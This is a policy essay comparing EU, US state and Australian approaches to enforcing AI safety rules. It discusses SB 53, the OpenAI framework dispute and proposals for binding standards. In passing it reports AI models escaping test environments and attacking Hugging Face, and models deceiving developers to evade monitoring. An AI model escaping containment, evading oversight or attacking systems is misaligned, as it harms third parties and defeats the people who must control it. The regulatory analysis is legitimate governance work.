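The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. The Commission's statements rule out the date of 29 August given by Mondaq. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the powers had come into use "this week" in an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman confirmed the requests the same day, according to Borak's *AI companies get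 information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published the following weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models. It covered how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they use the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

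By then the AI Office was also dealing with a more urgent matter, attacks by AI models. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Both companies told the Commission before the public knew, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and had sent them formal requests.

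On 6 November the Commission sent them more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

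According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, so larger fines for late reports would not lead them to report incidents they never detected.

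Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The EU system has therefore produced answers that a voluntary scheme could not have compelled, but it has not yet shown that it can correct any problems those answers reveal.

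### Whether the Act reaches a model that escapes during testing

Any proceedings will have to deal with a legal problem that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act applies to companies that place models on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (text accompanying Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model in internal testing, even if it breaks out and attacks someone.

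Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different reading from a Commission official. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading makes practical sense but fits the text poorly. The exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market, which ordinarily means supplying it to customers, and a model that escapes has not been supplied to anybody.

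Bloomberg's sources described a more promising argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. If a company later sold the model, the Commission could ask whether the company had assessed those risks properly. If the model was already on sale when the test took place, the research exclusion would not obviously apply. The answer to the Commission's question about which models were involved could therefore decide the case.

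The dispute also shows a limit of co-regulation, which is that experts can revise a code quickly but cannot use it to extend the statute. If the lawyers are right, then even if the Code had an excellent measure on containing models during tests, the Commission could not fine a company for ignoring it before release. Only an amendment to the Act would close this gap. The White House Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it, but it covers training as well as use, so on this point it may cover more than the Act does.

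### Is the Code voluntary in practice?

Critics object that a code is not really voluntary if companies that refuse to sign attract more scrutiny from an authority that can fine them billions. Mätzler provides some evidence for this, writing that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Companies that don't sign would then still be judged against the Code.

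Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon support the same conclusion. She described having outside experts test very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models and to try to make them misbehave, but it does not mention outside experts. The requirement to use them comes from the Code. Meta complained that the Code went beyond the Act, and a senior official seems to have treated one of the Code's requirements as part of the Act.

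Still, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 would bind Meta even if the Code had never existed. By not signing, Meta declined one method of showing compliance, and it remains free to propose another. The objection would carry more weight if the Commission still had its power under the original Article 56 to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). The amended text, which took effect on 27 July 2026, omits that power as part of a wider package that also delays other duties and eases paperwork for smaller firms (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

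The Code affects companies that never agreed to it, as critics say. It should be described more honestly for that reason, but this is a fairly weak reason to abandon it. An official who has to judge whether protection is "adequate" will use some standard, and companies can more easily plan for and challenge a published one. The Code would become compulsory if the AI Office refused to accept any other method, and nobody will know whether it does until it rules on a company that chose a different one. Such a company could challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which would decide what the Act requires and would not be bound by the Code.

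### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The more serious objection is that the AI Office may lack the capacity to do its job. Before its powers took effect, it had just over 140 staff, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds. They supervise some of the richest companies in the world, and the July amendments gave the office further work on AI systems that companies build on their own models. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph, who adds that there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models.

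The Commission can draw on outside help. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical assistance, including work on evaluating AI agents, according to the Commission's guidance on the Act. Businesses that build on a model can file complaints, which take the office little effort and may help it decide what to investigate.

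The Code's design also saves the AI Office labour, because companies do the testing and write the reports, and the Office mainly has to read, question and spot-check them. Forty specialists might manage that for a small number of frontier developers. But the saving depends on accurate reports. According to Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results. Pour Demain has long campaigned for a larger AI Office, but Virkkunen's admission that the Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers supports its case.

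More staff would not guarantee quick results. The Commission has a larger and more experienced team enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. It opened cases against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect and against other large platforms soon afterwards, but according to Christoph, none of these led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the cases still changed behaviour, because companies that had treated compliance as a formality saw the Commission request documents and publish preliminary findings. If the AI Office follows the same course, frontier developers will face questions well before they face fines, and the quality of those questions will show them how closely the office has read their reports.

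## The case for holding developers to their own published rules

California, New York and Illinois require less judgement from their officials than the European Union does. The EU's AI Office has to decide whether a developer's protection is "adequate". Under the three state laws, each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to publish the framework, making false statements about it or failing to follow it. A state lawyer compares what the company did with what it wrote, and no official has to decide what good safety practice is.

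Developers held to their own published rules can hardly call those rules unworkable, and the framework stays as easy to revise as a voluntary commitment. But each company also chooses how much to promise, and most of the arguments about this model are about that choice.

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

The main argument for the state model is that legislators don't yet know enough to write good safety standards, and that disclosure will help them learn. This approach was first outlined in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by an expert group advising the state's governor, which called it "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) develop it in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. They also worry about legislating too early, but add that waiting may leave society exposed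 to serious harm.

Proponents of holding developers to their own published rules would require information first. Companies would design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies would check the companies' claims. Legislators who wanted to require outside testing before every release, for example, would need to know how much time and access testers need with a model and which problems they tend to miss. They could compare testing methods with results if every large developer published how it uses outside testers and officials also received reports of serious failures.

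Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on safety incidents from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions to keep up with the most advanced models. None of these reports was due by 6 December 2026, so nobody can yet tell whether disclosure produces evidence good enough to base standards on. The public will also see less of that evidence than officials do, because the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the annual report on them will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

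SB 53 is fairly weak on the "verify" half of the approach. It doesn't require audits or give officials a new power to inspect models, and much of what they receive is a summary written by the company. The attorney general can still use general investigative powers, such as the subpoena OpenAI received over the Hugging Face attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), but a subpoena usually comes after someone suspects a problem.

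Singer and colleagues support the law but write that California must still strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the study's contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. That is a reason to read the study's support for the law with some care, though its argument about evidence doesn't depend on who makes it.

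### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

A frontier developer is a company whose models pass a threshold of computing power, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must write a framework, and the penalty clause covers only them. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would therefore break the law without risking a fine under it.

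**What the framework must describe.** The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The company must describe how it approaches ten topics:

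1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. setting thresholds for deciding when a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards against those risks;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models;
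8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum for any of these. A company must explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous to release, but the law doesn't set the threshold.

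The company must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It doesn't need permission or have to give advance notice, so it could change a rule just before releasing a model and publish the change weeks later. It is unclear from the text whether the old rule would still bind the company until the change is published.

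A large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the company took under its framework. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

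A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody was killed or injured, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under this clause.

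The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 probably depends on whether its models' conduct fits that description. An escape from a test environment seems like the kind of event legislators would want to learn from, so a law meant to gather evidence should require developers to report one whether or not it fits a disputed definition.

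SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it follows its framework, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees may be the only people who can tell that a company is describing safeguards it doesn't use.

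Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or failing to comply with its own framework. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so a long breach across several models might cost considerably more than $1 million.

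### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two states have followed it closely. New York's original law was tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to amend it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

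Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
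| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and an annual independent audit |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" the same topics | Describes how the company "approaches" the same topics |
| Changes to the framework | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
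| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Registration with the state | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every year |
| Maximum penalty for the main violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

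The shorter deadlines matter less than when they start. California's 15 days start when a developer "discovers" an incident, and a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which leaves much less room to delay. But both states copied California's narrow definition of an incident, and a faster deadline won't help when an event falls outside that definition.

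New York also differs from California in having an office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can write rules. Large developers pay for the office, which may consider requiring them to submit their frameworks or publish more information. If frameworks turn out to be too vague, New York could respond by regulation, while California would probably need another statute. New York's lawyers may also be able to argue from the words "in detail" that a vague framework already breaks the law. No court has yet ruled on how much detail is enough.

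### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that triggers extra safeguards under its safety framework. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

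The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework by leaving out some safeguards against misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Misalignment here means a model working against its developer by deceiving it, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states a general rule that the company will not deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy and therefore didn't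 require the safeguards.

OpenAI took the phrase "in conjunction with" from its safety report for the new model. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him and OpenAI should have either followed its plan or updated it before the release.

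In April 2025 an outside commentary called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale use inside the company. The "probably" gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the passage was ambiguous. But the company then had about ten months to rewrite the passage before it had to apply it, and I think that makes the late clarification hard to excuse.

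Even on OpenAI's reading, an outsider could not easily check the result. The company told Nolan that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relies on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI therefore decided for itself whether the safeguard applied, based on a capability it could not measure directly.

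To win a penalty for breach of the framework, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the framework required the safeguards for this model and that OpenAI had not put them in place. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. A claim that OpenAI had made false statements about its compliance would be harder still to win, because the company could say it had relied in good faith on a reasonable reading of an unclear text. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

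The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. As of 6 December 2026, no authority had announced a decision on the allegation. Experts questioned the same safeguard again in July after the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). California sued OpenAI over that attack in November, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance.

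The Midas Project could spot a possible breach within days because both the framework and the safety report were public. But a company that writes its own rules can also offer its own interpretation of them, and SB 53 has no procedure for settling their meaning before a release. Legislators could partly fix this fairly easily. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a statute could apply the same principle to safety frameworks. A company that wanted a narrower reading would then have to write it into the framework in advance.

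### Can a company protect itself by promising less?

A rule against ambiguity would not stop a company from making a clear but very weak promise. One developer might promise outside testers four weeks with every new model, while another promises to "seek external input where appropriate". If both give testers one week, only the first has broken its framework. The company that made the stronger promise has taken on more legal risk, so its lawyers have a good reason to suggest deleting the four-week commitment.

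Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he told Nolan how little SB 53 demands. As he described it, a company adopts "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicates honestly about it and changes it as needed. He was criticizing OpenAI for failing to meet such weak requirements, but his description is also a fair criticism of SB 53.

Supporters can reply that a company must still address all ten topics. A framework that omits internal use, for example, does not comply, and the company could face a penalty for publishing it. But this requirement does little to prevent vagueness, because "We consider internal risks case by case" arguably describes how a company approaches the topic. New York's requirement for detail is a better answer, particularly if its new office uses its power to write rules.

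Public notice of changes provides a stronger check. A company that deletes its four-week promise has to publish the new text and a justification, and journalists and rivals can compare the new text with the old. Companies can have honest reasons to make changes, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document" that the company expects to keep revising. The justification should help readers tell whether a company has found a better test or wants an easier one. But notice works only against a company that has already promised something specific, because a developer that starts with a vague framework never has to announce that it has weakened it.

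Pressure from peers might help with that. A framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a developer whose rivals all give testers four weeks would find it harder to justify giving them less. Signatories of the EU Code also have to satisfy the AI Office, which can challenge a weak framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, combines the EU's term "systemic risk" with a measure of harm close to SB 53's, so one document may be able to serve both legal systems. Having two frameworks creates a complication, though, because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title, and a company could leave its firmest promises in a document that it says was never meant to satisfy the law.

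Peer pressure can also weaken commitments. If the leading developers all make their promises vaguer, the consensus becomes vaguer too, and no company stands out.

In August 2026, the month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53. This is some evidence that developers want more than to reduce their legal exposure, although it is much easier for a company to support a stronger law in general than to accept a specific duty.

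Raising the fines alone could backfire. With a maximum of $1 million per violation, a company with billions in revenue has little financial reason either to obey its framework or to weaken it. A $1 billion fine would make violations expensive, but it would also make specific promises riskier, so the company might weaken them. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation avoids this problem because a public agency has to approve each company's rules against a legal minimum. None of the three states requires that approval. If they want much larger penalties, they will probably need to set minimum requirements as well, so that a company cannot avoid the penalties by weakening its promises.

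## The case for binding standards with direct penalties

A developer that answers only for its own promises can lower its legal risk by promising less, unless a public authority sets the minimum for everyone. Advocates of binding standards want such an authority to decide how safe a frontier model has to be, with the power to fine a company, give it orders or refuse it a licence the first time it falls short.

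Supporters of binding standards start by arguing that AI companies have too little incentive to test their models for safety. Testing costs money and delays a release, so a company that does less of it gets to market sooner. If its model then helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who had no say in how thoroughly the company tested the model. Even a well-meaning company will tend to spend less on safety than those people would want, and competition from less careful rivals pushes it to spend less still.

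Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, finds evidence of competitive pressure in the companies' own documents. Anthropic's framework at the time allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached or approached a dangerous level of capability without adequate protection. Ayobami calls this understandable for a company facing competition, but argues that competing developers should never make that decision.

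Advocates also object to letting companies write the rules they will be judged by. According to Ayobami, Meta's framework required safeguards only once a model had every capability needed to carry out a threat, while OpenAI and Anthropic might act on partial signs of danger. If two companies tested very similar models, one could therefore halt its release while the other went ahead, and both would have followed their own rules.

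### What a binding standard might contain

Ayobami would apply one set of rules to every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A regulator could also bring in projects between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations if they looked dangerous for other reasons, such as a focus on advanced cyberattacks. The rules would work in three steps:

1. The regulator defines four levels of risk by listing tasks. On autonomy, for instance, a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic is at level 3, and one that can run the whole of AI research at a competitive cost is at level 4. Any one task on the list, or another of equal difficulty, is enough.
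2. Each level has fixed consequences. A company may not release a level 3 model unless its safeguards bring the risk down to medium. If it expects a model to reach level 4 before the next round of tests, it must stop development until it has adequate safeguards.
3. The company reports its tests before release and any problems afterwards. Government-accredited auditors check the reports, and the regulator can carry out its own audits.

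Fines and a licence requirement before release would enforce Ayobami's standard. The lists of tasks improve on terms such as "significant uplift", which Meta used and which two experts could easily interpret differently. But "medium" risk is hardly more precise than "significant uplift". The standard is fairly clear about when a company has to act, but much less clear about what action would be enough.

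The model for dividing the work comes from American banking. Before the 2008 crisis, banks wrote the economic scenarios for their own stress tests. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve began to supply common scenarios, though each bank could still estimate its losses with its own methods. An AI regulator could similarly set the tests and let developers run them. The results would be comparable, and officials would not need to know each model as well as its developer does.

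Other advocates, including Amodei and Aguirre, put more weight on a government power to stop a release than on fining a company afterwards.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a more theoretical reason for giving a public body such powers. Rost argues that accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that a competent body can make the company justify it, and that this body can impose consequences. Comparing six ways of governing AI, Rost finds that developers' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. Rost gives American regulation of medical devices that use AI the top rating for accountability, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation.

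The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot separate the effects of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems. Most of the devices are also narrow systems that FDA reviewers can still assess. A legislature could quite quickly give an AI regulator the FDA's powers, but not an equal understanding of the products it regulates.

### Why Australia's telephone regulator gave up on codes

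Australia has tried several combinations of industry-written rules and public penalties. Under its Telecommunications Act of 1997, the telephone industry drafted codes and the regulator, ACMA, registered them. Until this year, a company that broke a registered code faced only a formal warning or a direction to comply. ACMA could seek a penalty, of up to A$250,000, only if the company then disobeyed the direction. A company therefore could not be fined for a first breach, however much harm it did.

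ACMA (2020) told a government review that in the financial year 2019–20 it completed 16 investigations under the main consumer code, which led to two warnings and 11 directions. Customers had complained to the industry's ombudsman more than 100,000 times a year since 2006–07.

The system also treated similar failures differently. ACMA could immediately seek a penalty against a company that failed to give customers a fact sheet about the national broadband network, because that duty came from a standard ACMA had written. But if the company failed to provide a summary of a phone plan, ACMA had to start with a warning or a direction, because that duty came from an industry code.

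ACMA thought the industry's process for writing codes was as much of a problem as the weak penalties. A committee drafted the codes and compromised to reach agreement, so some clauses required a company only to "take steps" towards a result. ACMA could comment on a draft but not change it. It also had limited room to refuse a weak code, because refusal might leave customers with an outdated code or none. It warned that many rules in the existing codes were too unclear to be made enforceable as written.

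ACMA's criticism of the drafting is persuasive because it quoted the wording, and a duty to "take steps" leaves plenty of room to argue about whether a company has broken it. But ACMA was not neutral, since it was asking for more power, and the complaint figures don't prove that fines would have reduced complaints.

### What the 2025 amendments changed

In August 2025, the government introduced a bill to change the system, and Parliament had passed it by mid-October 2026. The Parliamentary Library's *Telecommunications Amendment (Enhancing Consumer Safeguards) Bill 2025* (2025), a briefing for members, explains that every company in the relevant part of the industry must now follow a registered code, and ACMA can act on a first breach. The maximum penalty is the greater of about A$10 million, which is 40 times the old maximum, and three times what the company gained. If a court can't work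 out the gain, it can use 30% of the company's turnover during the breach.

The amendments also strengthen the sanctions at the middle and top of the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. ACMA can issue fines without going to court, and the minister can raise these to as much as a fifth of the maximum court penalty. The largest such fine in 2020 was A$13,320. Telephone and internet providers must also register, and ACMA can remove a dangerous provider from the market by revoking its registration. The government told Parliament that it expected courts to impose penalties mainly for the most serious breaches or after other measures had failed, so direct enforcement need not mean a fine for every lapse.

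The evidence before Parliament came mostly from practical experience. The minister who introduced an earlier version of the bill, which lapsed before the 2025 election, emphasised the delay built into the two-step process. In a speech published by the Australian Government, the minister said nobody wanted an industry that treated penalties as a "cost of doing business". Consumer groups, the ombudsman, ACMA and the industry's own association supported the change. Orange City Life's *Telcos face stiffer penalties for misleading customers* describes how failures at the two largest companies added to the pressure. In September 2025, an outage at Optus left customers unable to call the emergency number for 14 hours, and reports linked it to two deaths.

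All this shows that the old system was slow and unpopular, but it is much weaker evidence that larger fines will make telephone companies behave better. The Parliamentary Library also recounts a news report that ACMA had agreed to reduce a fine on Optus for public safety breaches and had let the company proofread the press release. ACMA replied that it had followed its enforcement policy. If the critics were right, part of the problem was ACMA's reluctance to use the powers it had, and raising the maximum fine wouldn't fix that.

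A Senate committee also objected that the bill let ACMA take direct action over breaches that occurred before the change, when a company would have expected a direction first. The higher maximum penalties apply only to conduct after the change. AI developers could make the same complaint if a legislature suddenly attached penalties to frameworks they had written as statements of intent.

Parliament changed the penalty for breaking a code but left the industry to write it. ACMA went further with the main consumer code and took over the writing. The industry began revising that code in 2023, and in October 2025 ACMA rejected the new version because its protections on selling, credit checks and disconnection were weak, according to Digital Policy Alert. ACMA gave the industry 30 days to fix the problems. In March 2026 it announced that it still had no "code capable of registration" and would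 write an enforceable standard itself (ACMA, 2026). The Internet Association of Australia, which represents internet providers, said it was "deeply disappointed".

### The online safety codes and AI chatbots

Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 also lets industry write the first draft, but it gives the regulator more power. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, may register a code only if it provides appropriate community safeguards, and she can impose her own standard if it doesn't. eSafety explains that Parliament can strike down her standards but doesn't review the codes. An industry draft can therefore become binding without any elected body considering it.

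The Commissioner used that position when industry groups drafted nine codes to protect children from pornography and other unsuitable material. The drafts were due in December 2024, but the groups obtained two extensions. In April 2025 she told them that none of the drafts gave enough protection and set 20 May as the final date for better ones, according to eSafety. She later registered all nine codes. Her power to write the rules herself probably helped, although the telephone industry faced a similar threat from ACMA and still failed to produce an acceptable code.

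Three of the codes took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care*. The later group covers generative AI services and AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner (eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*). A companion's provider must offer information about crisis and mental health services, and must either prevent the companion from producing sexually explicit and similar content for children or check users' ages.

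According to eSafety, the penalty of up to A$49.5 million applies to breach of a direction to comply with the chatbot codes, though many summaries attach it to breach of the codes themselves. The codes therefore still have the two-step process that Parliament has just abolished for telephone companies, although the penalty at the second step is nearly 200 times the old telephone maximum.

The Commissioner has a quicker power to demand information. In October 2025 she sent legal notices to four companies that provide AI companions, including Character.AI, which risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day if they failed to answer. By March 2026 some of the four had improved their age checks. The new codes were about to take effect, so the notices may not have been the main reason. Still, these companies made changes when the only immediate penalty they faced was for failing to answer.

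On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament voted to replace the online codes with a Digital Duty of Care. Online services, including AI chatbots, will have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm (Biometric Update, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*, 2026). The law takes effect in a year (Daily Maverick, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). It also lets users sue for damages without going through the regulator.

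| Australian system | Who writes the rule | What can lead to a penalty | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone codes before the reform | Industry | Disobeying a direction to follow the code | A$250,000 |
| Telephone codes after the reform | Industry | Breaking the code | About A$10 million, or more if based on gains or turnover |
| Online safety codes | Industry, unless the Commissioner imposes a standard | Disobeying a direction to follow the code | A$49.5 million |
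| Digital Duty of Care, from late 2027 | Parliament | Breaking the duty | A$109 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is greater |

The new duty carries the largest penalty but is the least precise rule. Technology companies complain that it is too vague to follow, and some industry groups warn that platforms will remove too much content as a precaution. A developer facing a similar duty might make its model refuse harmless questions about chemistry. ACMA, by contrast, wants its planned telephone standard to combine clear obligations with stronger penalties. ACMA's approach looks better for an AI regulator that expects companies to contest every fine.

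### Objections to government-set standards

Opponents worry that a binding rule will be outdated almost as soon as it takes effect. Ayobami concedes that developers may find ways to build dangerous models with less computing power, so the proposal lets a regulator examine models below the main threshold. The lists of tasks would also need frequent revision.

But industry codes can be slow too. Australia's telephone companies spent more than two years on a code revision that ACMA couldn't register. One developer can rewrite its own framework in weeks, while a group of rivals has to negotiate every clause. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer individual frameworks to any common rule, but little reason to prefer an industry code to a regulator's standard. ACMA's own standard must go through public consultation, so it won't be quick either.

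The objection that regulators know too little is harder to answer. Ayobami accepts that developers are better placed than officials to test their models and judge whether safeguards work. A regulator that misunderstands a risk could require useless tests, and large fines would make companies put effort into them. The banking model reduces the problem because companies run the tests, but someone still has to choose the scenarios. The Federal Reserve could draw on many past recessions, while an AI regulator has only a few years of incidents to study.

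Fines may also discourage companies from reporting faults. Ayobami would require developers to tell the regulator about newly discovered vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse. If each report could become evidence in a case against the company, its lawyers might advise staff to put less in writing, and its engineers might search less thoroughly for problems.

A legislature could deal with part of this by punishing concealment of a fault more severely than the fault, and by reducing the fine for a company that reports promptly. The eSafety Commissioner's daily penalties for unanswered notices follow similar logic. These measures wouldn't help if a company avoided discovering its faults, so the law would also have to penalise failure to run the required tests.

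### How far Australia's experience applies to frontier AI

It is too early to tell from Australia whether heavy fines improve behaviour. The new telephone penalties are only weeks old, and the Digital Duty of Care won't apply until late 2027. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the duty if he wins the 2028 election, according to WSOC-TV's *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*. It may therefore not last long enough to provide much evidence.

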